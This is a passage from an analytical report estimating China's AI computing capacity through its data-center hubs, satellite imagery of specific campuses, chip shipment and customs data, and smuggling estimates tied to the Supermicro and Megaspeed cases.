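| Zhangjiakou, Hebei | Alibaba, Tencent, Chindata, GDS, VNET, China Mobile, China Unicom | Serves Beijing; several model developers present, but no identified training site |
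| Gui'an, Guizhou | Huawei, Tencent, Apple, state telecoms | Storage and cloud services; to supply Guangzhou |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | Meili Cloud, mostly state telecoms | Cloud services; no specific link to training |
| Qingyang, Gansu | Kingsoft Cloud, Huawei, state telecoms | To supply Chengdu and Chongqing |
| Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei and state telecoms | To supply the Yangtze River Delta; fast responses for AI applications |
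| Shaoguan, Guangdong | Builders not named in the survey | To supplement data centers in the Pearl River Delta |

Zhangjiakou is the strongest candidate for training among these six. Alibaba opened a large site there in 2016, and Tencent has one in Huailai, a county on the border with Beijing. Chindata, which runs several more, earned most of its revenue from ByteDance. Zhangjiakou was China's largest base for AI computing until Ulanqab overtook it, so some of the chips that trained existing Chinese models may well be there. This is an inference from which companies are there, since no public report connects a Zhangjiakou building with a named model.

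The programme also covers data storage. Apple put its first Chinese data center in Gui'an to store its Chinese users' data, as a 2017 law requires. Huawei's campus there also serves as a "training base", a term that refers to training up to 10,000 employees and partners a year rather than AI models.

Wuhu plans a much larger project, at a reported $37 billion, on former farmland. Tom's Hardware says new data centers near big populations will handle inference, while operators convert existing remote ones to training. If that is right, Wuhu's size is weak evidence of training, and an older data center in remote Gansu would be a more likely training site than its age suggests.

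### Testing the inference

Cheap electricity is the first reason to link western hubs with frontier training. Power in Ulanqab costs 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* reports that Wang considers the price the decisive factor. A price 0.05 yuan lower would save a gigawatt data center about 440 million yuan a year. Caixin's figure of 5 billion yuan in annual savings would require an alternative site that pays about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which is very expensive. Even the smaller saving is a good reason to move, and the region also has plots large enough for the dense groups of chips that a big training run needs.

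Training can also be done far from users, because nobody is waiting for a reply during a run. A delay of a few milliseconds between Beijing and the data center hardly matters to the engineers monitoring the run.

But Ulanqab is close enough to Beijing for inference, so training's greater tolerance of delay is no reason to expect training there instead. A signal takes 4 milliseconds to travel to Beijing and back, or 2 milliseconds one way. The 2021 implementation plan allows up to 20 milliseconds one way for data centers in a cluster, and up to 10 for the small urban ones that serve high-frequency trading and connected cars, so Ulanqab easily meets the stricter limit. A chatbot takes far longer to write a sentence than the signal takes to travel. Cheap electricity is at least as attractive for inference as for training, because inference goes on for as long as a model has users. DeepSeek's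 plans are more consistent with inference also going west for cheap electricity than with the theory that training goes west while inference goes east.

The hubs are also so large that knowing a chip is in one reveals little about whether it trains frontier models. The eight hubs take in all or part of 14 of the 31 mainland provinces, including the richest. Suppose they hold 60% of China's AI chips, in line with the government's target for new capacity. Even if every chip used for frontier training were in a hub, learning that a particular chip was in one would raise the probability that it trains frontier models by a factor of only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, for example from 10% to 17%. If three-quarters of the training chips were in hubs, the factor would fall to 1.25. A location in Inner Mongolia is more informative because the region has only a seventh of the country's computing. It could raise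 the probability as much as sevenfold, but only if all frontier training happened there.

It almost certainly doesn't. Some of the likeliest places for training are outside the hubs altogether:

- Datong, in Shanxi province, has a climate like Inner Mongolia's and large Chindata campuses. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, a vendor's list, describes one Datong campus as suitable for advanced training and inference.
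- Zhengzhou, in Henan, has opened the first phase of an AI cluster that is to exceed 100,000 petaflops, according to China Daily. At 16-bit precision that would be over 100,000 H100e.
- In Xinjiang and Qinghai, as The Asia Business Daily relayed from Bloomberg, observers expected the planned desert data centers to train models for companies such as DeepSeek. This was one of the most explicit public links between a western location and training, and neither region is a hub.

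Even a city inside a hub may get computing power from outside it. In June 2026 Chongqing's government published a plan to support clusters of at least 10,000 chips in Xinjiang that would supply Chongqing (重庆市人民政府办公厅, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, 2026). Officials called the clusters "token factories", which suggests they would run inference, since tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces. An analyst who searched only Chongqing's official cluster would miss the Xinjiang sites.

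The programme therefore helps more in finding new construction than in finding today's training runs. The best area to watch is a belt northwest and west of Beijing that runs through Zhangjiakou, Datong and Ulanqab to Horinger. It crosses the hub boundaries, but it has cheap power and access to Beijing, and Alibaba, Huawei and the companies that lease data centers to ByteDance are all there. A rival could photograph the whole belt regularly at modest cost and would probably catch most of the gigawatt campuses that open before 2030. It would still have to work out which of more than a hundred projects are training sites, and the images would miss any run in an older eastern data center, in Xinjiang or abroad.

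## Satellite images of Chinese AI campuses

Cooling equipment is harder for a company to hide than a lease or a web page. AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment for removing it usually stands outdoors, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives this as a main reason outsiders can find large data centers. Epoch AI's database of these sites is the best free source on what Chinese AI campuses contain. Outsiders can't see the chips, so the database estimates them from the fans visible in satellite images, and each step of the estimate adds some error.

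### Finding and dating a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually first learn of a data center from company announcements, news, social media or other databases, and then look for it in satellite images, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If they know only the city or county, they scan the area in Google Earth and in images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent but coarse, with each pixel covering 10 metres, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch AI's data. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers spotted a large patch of cleared land, zoomed in, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data center in Ohio and came across new ones belonging to Amazon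 and Microsoft.

Once researchers have a location, they buy sharper images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, or pay for a satellite to take new ones. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel. Images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Even at $15, imaging an area 100 kilometres square once would cost $150,000. A government could pay that every month, but a research group has to know roughly where to look before it buys.

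Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling units** are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators** stand in a row beside the building. They are usually diesel and have no fans, though exhaust stacks may be visible.
- **A substation** connects the site to the grid. American substations are usually open slabs covered with electrical equipment. Chinese ones are often inside a building, so the analyst has to look for the cables coming out.

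A Federation of American Scientists study describes much the same features and adds that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The overlap is weak corroboration because the study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

Repeated images then show when workers cleared the land, finished the roof and installed the cooling. If there is no direct sign that the computers are running, Epoch AI often assumes that they start three months after the building is complete. In China, this method requires fairly frequent images. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100-megawatt data center in under 12 months, so an analyst with one image a year could miss the whole construction period.

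In the United States, permits are a useful check on power estimates made from satellite images. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Chinese sites generally offer fewer such documents, so estimates of their power depend more on the cooling equipment visible in the images.

### From fans to megawatts

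Data centers use several kinds of cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant, while a cooling tower evaporates water. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of commercial products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. An analyst identifies the type, counts the units and calculates:

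IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The formula includes the overhead because the cooling also has to remove heat from lights and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by another factor, normally 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts, using standard conversions.

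Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's estimates were almost exactly right in both. Where it had another reference value, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a campus estimated at 200 megawatts, that means a range of about 143 to 280 megawatts.

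These results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little. The errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model using the same reference data. Its worked examples are also all American. Going by product specifications alone, the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts knew the estimate was wrong because no building of that size could use so much power, but a 50% error would have been much harder to notice. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of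 AI chips.

### From megawatts to chips

Three more formulas lead from power to computing capacity:

Chip count = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Performance = chip count × 8-bit operations per second per chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same servers as the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside those servers. The last number is the speed of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Frontier training runs mostly don't use sparsity.

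The analyst therefore has to decide first which chip the building contains. Companies occasionally announce what they have installed. When they don't, Epoch AI infers the chip from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. This is fairly safe for companies that fill their buildings with their own chips, as Google and Huawei do. ByteDance and Alibaba buy chips from several suppliers, so an analyst who identifies the owner correctly may still get the chip wrong.

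### Huawei Horinger, building by building

Huawei's campus at Horinger is an unusually good test of the method because Huawei makes its own chips. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of the campus, the latest from August 2026.

Cottier and Bye excluded the sparsely cooled north zone. Of the two northern buildings they show in close-up, one had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the other had no cooling equipment they could identify. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for a given space, so a building full of them would need far more cooling than either building appeared to have. The cooling had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that workers were still installing it.

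That left the four densely cooled buildings, two in the south zone and two in the west, with 286 megawatts between them. The table shows what Epoch AI counts for each, after a reduction for empty racks:

| Building | Evidence that it is running | Counted from | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (west) | Moving fans, later vapour | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 (south) | Moving fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
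| 5 (south) | Moving fans | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 (west) | None yet | December 2026 (expected) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |

Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan blade leaves coloured ghosts in a still image. Vapour above a cooling tower suggests that the tower is in use, evaporating water. The analysts were fairly cautious with this evidence. Building 4 already had cooling towers in March 2026, but they saw no vapour and there was a crane overhead, so they didn't count the building until May. For Building 2, they have only a local government notice that it passed a completion step in September, and they added three months for installing servers.

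Moving fans show that equipment is removing heat, but not how much. They also may not mean that a data center has opened. In the copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia (2026), the notes on a Meta site in Utah describe only a few fans turning in September 2025, with construction equipment still around. Epoch AI concluded that Meta was testing the buildings and dated their opening to December. Building 1 at Horinger has two sightings of moving fans, nine months apart, so it is almost certainly in use. Building 5, which accounts for half the compute counted so far, has only one sighting.

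The reduction for empty racks uses the surrounding district's occupancy of about 76%. Applied to 286 megawatts, it gives 217, which agrees with the table's total of 216. The three running buildings make up 170 of that. The 76% figure is probably the least certain number in the calculation, because the district also contains ordinary data centers for telecom companies and banks, and their occupancy is weak evidence of how full Huawei's AI halls are. The three running buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if full and about 53,000 if half full.

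The estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs provide nearly all of the 81,000 H100e, and the 8,000 older 910Bs are all in Building 1. If the cooling model is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, that alone could put the true total as low as 58,000 H100e or as high as 113,000. The 90% confidence interval should be wider than this, because the occupancy and the chips are also uncertain, and it runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

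Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's sales. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. That share is believable for a flagship site, but the check doesn't rule out a campus with half or twice as many chips.

The 81,000 H100e may not form one machine either. Epoch AI's *Data centers* explains that the database normally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. The two running buildings in the south zone together have about 62,000 H100e, and the one in the west zone has 19,000. A developer could use all three buildings for one training run only if Huawei has linked the zones with a fast enough network, and the images don't show whether it has.

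### Horinger and Colossus 2

The database now lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e. Horinger has 5.5% of that computing capacity, down from the 7% that Cottier and Bye reported. Its power capacity is 170 megawatts, about 14% of Colossus 2's 1,246. Colossus 2 gets roughly two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt because its chips are more efficient. Anyone who compared the two sites by their cooling equipment alone would therefore greatly underestimate how far behind China is.

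The difference in efficiency may grow. Huawei is adding one more building at Horinger, Building 6, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028 with the new Ascend 950 chips. It would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 2.1 in the buildings already running. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Horinger's projected total of 141,000 H100e would be less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

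### Ulanqab and Wuhu

Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs for other large AI data centers and studied several leading candidates in depth. They concluded that only VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab and another Huawei campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The Ulanqab campus has the higher published estimate, at 123,000 H100 equivalents and 221 megawatts. Workers began clearing the land in March 2024, and Epoch AI counts four buildings as running since December 2025. The evidence that they are running is weaker than at Horinger, because Epoch AI reports no moving fans or vapour and relies on the standard assumption that servers go in within three months of a building's completion. Its latest high-resolution image is from May 2026.

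Ulanqab's lead over Horinger may not be real. The Ulanqab entry doesn't mention a reduction for empty racks. It also uses about 1.8 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 2.1 at Horinger, although both entries assume 910Cs. With Horinger's occupancy and ratio of power to compute, Ulanqab's 221 megawatts would come to about 80,000 H100e, practically the same as Horinger. There may be good reasons for treating the two campuses differently, but the ranking of China's largest known AI sites depends on these differences.

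The owner and user of the Ulanqab campus are also uncertain. Epoch AI grades such identifications as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and it marks ByteDance as speculative for both roles. This makes the compute estimate less certain too, because it depends partly on who bought the chips. If the tenant had filled the campus with H20s, the campus would have only about 42,000 H100e.

Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 700 megawatts and 388,000 H100e by September 2027, assuming its ratio of compute to power stays the same. If the new buildings received Ascend 950s, at the ratio expected for Horinger's Building 6, the total would be closer to 250,000 H100e. The power forecast is safer than the compute forecast because construction is visible. In May, one of the new buildings had all its chillers and lacked only a roof.

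Wuhu is useful mainly as a comparison for Horinger, because Huawei uses similar buildings at both sites. One building at Wuhu took an estimated 550 days to become fully operational, and Epoch AI used that figure to help predict when Horinger's next building will open. Standard designs make a company's later sites easier to recognise and date, but they also mean that if analysts have misread one Huawei building, they have probably misread several. According to Tom's Hardware, the wider Wuhu development covers a 760-acre island (about three square kilometres), so regular high-resolution images of the whole island would cost very little.

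### Zhangbei and the problem of the chip

Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, a county in Hebei province northwest of Beijing, has 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Horinger's 170. But Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts the campus's computing capacity at 32,000 H100e, well under half of Horinger's.

The images show Alibaba adding cooling in two stages. By September 2025, three buildings had new chillers and power lines ran to a large, new-looking substation, so Epoch AI counted those buildings as running. In December, the other three buildings also had chillers, but some of the chillers had snow in their fan openings. A working chiller blows out warm air that would melt the snow, so those units were idle. Epoch AI still counts all six buildings as running from early January 2026 because it expected Alibaba to finish within days. It has no high-resolution image since December, so half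 of Zhangbei's estimated compute depends on that expectation.

This doesn't explain the difference from Horinger, because the estimate already assumes that all six buildings are running. The estimates differ because Epoch AI thinks Zhangbei uses Nvidia's weakened H20 chips. Globaia's copy of the data lists 213,211 of them. Each H20 is equivalent to only about 0.15 H100e but still needs nearly 800 watts, including its share of the power for other equipment.

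The table shows what the same 169 megawatts would support with other chips. The power per chip comes from Epoch AI's figures for four sites: Zhangbei, VNET's Ulanqab campus, an H100 site in Virginia and a B200 site in Norway.

| If the chips were | IT power per chip | Number of chips | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.79 kW | 213,000 | 32,000 H100e |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.37 kW | 124,000 | 94,000 H100e |
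| Nvidia H100 | 1.40 kW | 121,000 | 121,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.09 kW | 81,000 | 204,000 H100e |

An analyst could therefore get estimates that differ by a factor of six from the same cooling equipment. The bottom two rows are much less likely than the others, since Nvidia is not allowed to sell either chip freely to China and smuggling 80,000 of them to one campus would be very hard. But H20s and 910Cs are both common in Chinese data centers, and the choice between them changes the estimate threefold. That difference is far larger than the cooling model's usual error, and sharper images would not reduce it.

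H100e also understates the H20's value for some purposes because it ignores memory. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, which helps in serving models to users. If Epoch AI is right about the chips, Zhangbei could be a very capable site for answering queries but a poor one for frontier training.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is difficult to tell from them what type of chips a site has, how many there are, or how much electricity they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images are still valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Epoch AI's tests suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating electricity use. They were largely right about chips, except at sites where the chips can be inferred from who the owner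 is.

### Users and workloads

Ownership and use are even harder to establish from satellite images. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes has no idea who uses a data center, or what share of it they use, even when its analysis of the building is good. A landlord could replace ByteDance with Tencent without changing the cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI lists Alibaba as only the "likely" user at Zhangbei, even though Alibaba owns the chips there.

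Satellite images also can't distinguish training from serving, and they show very little about how hard the chips are working, because each image records a single moment in daylight. Epoch AI notes that data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. It sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is running, but a foreign researcher would struggle to fly one over Inner Mongolia. Governments have radar, heat sensors and classified satellites that may do better.

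### The sites nobody has photographed

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It compared the compute at the sites in the database with its estimate of all AI chips sold. The database has grown from 86 sites in September to 99, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

In early September Globaia counted only three Chinese sites among the 86, and attributed the low number to limits on what outsiders can verify. At least four Chinese sites now have entries: Horinger, Ulanqab, Wuhu and Zhangbei. Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have an estimated 236,000 H100e, about 12% of the roughly two million that China seems to have had at the end of 2025.

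Some of the omissions follow from Epoch AI's rules. It mostly includes data centers that opened in 2024 or later and prioritizes the largest, though with a lower size threshold outside the United States. An older building near Shanghai whose owner has replaced web servers with AI chips could easily fall outside these rules. Many sites under 100 megawatts could too, and Epoch AI admits that these may add up to significant compute. Small data centers are also harder to recognize, particularly in cities, where they may occupy part of an existing building.

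This is a serious weakness for frontier training, because the best chips need the least power for a given amount of computing. About 32,000 B200s would equal Horinger's 81,000 H100e and need only 67 megawatts. If a Chinese developer had obtained that many, its training site could have less than half of Horinger's cooling and attract much less attention. A search that starts with the biggest roofs will tend to find domestic chips and H20s first, although a developer with a choice would rather train on better chips.

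Even a large campus can be hard to find. In July 2026, TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* reported that Zhipu, or Z.ai, had finished a data center for training and developing its frontier models, and that part of it was already running. A rival would want to find such a site, but Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reported that the source of the news did not say where it was. Later reporting placed a Zhipu project of about that size in the same part of China as Ulanqab but gave no address.

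Most of the site may be empty. At the ratio assumed for Ulanqab, a gigawatt of IT power would be enough for about 730,000 910Cs, and Huawei shipped only about 812,000 AI chips in total in 2025. That might explain why Cottier and Bye, writing four months after the announcement, did not name the site among the campuses likely to match Horinger, or they may not have found it. Someone may even have a good image of the campus already without knowing whose campus it is.

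TechNode reports that Zhipu also has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Ten thousand 910Cs would need about 14 megawatts, a third of Epoch AI's figure for Horinger's smallest running building. Zhipu may well have trained its already released models on clusters like these, and little on the roof would distinguish them from any other data center.

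## Chip shipments, customs records and smuggling estimates

Analysts have used satellite images to estimate the AI compute at a handful of Chinese campuses. To know how much these estimates leave out, they need a national total. Researchers can estimate that total without knowing where the chips are, because chip sales leave more traces than installations do. Chipmakers report sales to investors, customs officers record servers at the border, and prosecutors describe smuggling routes.

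### Adding up the sources

Chips in China were legally imported, produced by Chinese companies, or smuggled in. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the supply from each source and adds the chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published it after American prosecutors announced a large smuggling case in March 2026, but most of the data run only to about the end of 2025.

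| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

(A companion article rounds the total to 2.7 million.)

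Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's chip supply because Nvidia and AMD, its smaller American competitor, are listed companies whose accounts give a fair idea of their sales to China. Most of these chips were H20s, of which China bought about 1.5 million, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in computing power. About 116,000 H800s, an earlier export model with the H100's full arithmetic speed, provide about half as much.

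Huawei's 910B and 910C provide 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from domestic production. The next largest supplier, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, provides about 70,000. Huawei's chips are not entirely domestic, however. Epoch AI notes that the 910C used processor silicon from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Because fast memory is scarce, analysts can also use its supply to estimate production. For 2026, Epoch AI added up the memory Huawei could get from each supplier and estimated that it could finish 1.5 million chips. That estimate is too low if Huawei has a memory stockpile that outsiders don't know about.

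Legal imports have added very little since then, because few H200s have reached China. The market research firm TrendForce expected domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026).

### Working backwards from demand

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino tried to reach the same total from the other direction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* asks how many chips China would need for the AI work it does:

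1. Serving every chatbot, business customer, recommendation system and surveillance camera takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. The sum is about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in operation at any moment, and divides by 0.2 to get 2.8 million.

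The two authors compared their totals only after finishing, and the totals almost matched. The match is weak support for either number, because Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. A range that wide would have agreed with most reasonable supply estimates, and Corvino acknowledges that both authors may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

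The demand calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes chips that are waiting for requests or sitting unused between training runs. If 20% is the share of chips running at a given moment, Corvino should have applied it only to the running compute, which is 237,000 H100e for serving users plus an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum by 20% would give a total of about 1.4 million H100e.

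The two totals also may not cover the same chips. Corvino defines the 20% as a share of the chips China has bought, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips in other countries. Without those, the supply estimate is 1.8 million, just below the bottom of Corvino's range.

Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI combined customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production and found that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips China made itself. The United States had 72%. Zakaria quotes a world total of 20 million H100e, and 10% of that is two million. The match is loose, because the customs estimate came out in October 2026 and may include chips from this year. Customs product codes also can't separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply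 chain*, so an analyst has to estimate how much of each shipment counts.

There may also be an official figure. A reader commented under Zakaria's article that a speech on a Chinese government website put China's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit petaflops, they equal about 1.6 million H100e. All these figures are compatible with roughly two million H100e inside China at the end of 2025, but none is precise enough to rule out 1.5 million or 2.5 million.

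### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Smuggling is the least certain part of the domestic total. The most detailed public attempt to measure it is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). A smuggler has to get a chip out of the legal supply chain and then deliver it to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total at each point.

The researchers listed every public allegation of diversion from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving customers of the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 H100e. The other ten range from six chips, moved by a college student, to about 10,000.

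The researchers then reduced these figures to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and divided the result by the share of smuggling they thought had been detected. This share affects the estimate more than any other number in the study, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The study's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. For every 100,000 H100e of proven smuggling, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25%, and a million at 10%.

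Detection may be better for chips than for most contraband, partly because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often trace earlier shipments as well. But some investigations stay secret for a long time, and one more case the size of Supermicro would change the smuggling estimates a great deal.

The resale estimate starts from sales within China. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal there, so sellers advertise, and journalists have talked to many of them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for higher sales while the United States was blocking the H20 in 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips in about three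 months. It then scaled up the result, assuming that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers because the final user arranges the import.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval has a higher minimum than either method's own interval. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two distributions, with more weight on diversion, and averaging narrows the range. That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated, but several cases appear in both, and some of the servers that the *Financial Times* saw on sale may have been the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The published interval is therefore probably a little too narrow.

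### Comparison with earlier estimates

The first estimate of this kind came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a check, they used the number of online listings to estimate that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

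The table gives the median estimates in H100e. The CNAS figure is Epoch AI's conversion.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

These three estimates are far from independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, treating every chip as an H100, and adapted the CNAS method for 2025. Epoch AI took its number of sellers in 2024 and most of its assumptions about sales per seller from CNAS, and it thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for comments. All three studies depend on a small number of newspaper investigations. Their agreement suggests that the press reports support a figure of roughly this size, but if reporters missed a large part of the trade, all three estimates would be too low.

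Much of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI thinks that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, which each count as 2.5 H100s. The estimates are also sensitive to news. The Supermicro indictment raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. One of them, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The trial has moved to March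 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to an intermediary in Southeast Asia, and not all of them necessarily reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, delivered in April and May 2025, but says elsewhere that most of the intermediary's orders went there. If the chips were typical of the whole case, $510 million would have bought about 16,000 of them, or 29,000 H100e, which is over a third of the compute at Horinger.

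The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled. They could also be in storage, in transit or legally resold elsewhere, so Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

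American investigators have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia put it on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without asserting that any took place.

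Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, and Nvidia has called the allegations "debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed hired an American law firm in November to lead a full count of its chips. If a credible count found all the chips, Epoch AI's list of allegations would shrink by about 40%. Its estimate of total smuggling would fall by less, because the model already discounts this case heavily.

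### The gap in the Malaysian trade data

Trade statistics contain evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. Every legal shipment should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to deceive Malaysian officials, because the servers are leaving in breach of American rules, but much less reason to deceive Chinese customs.

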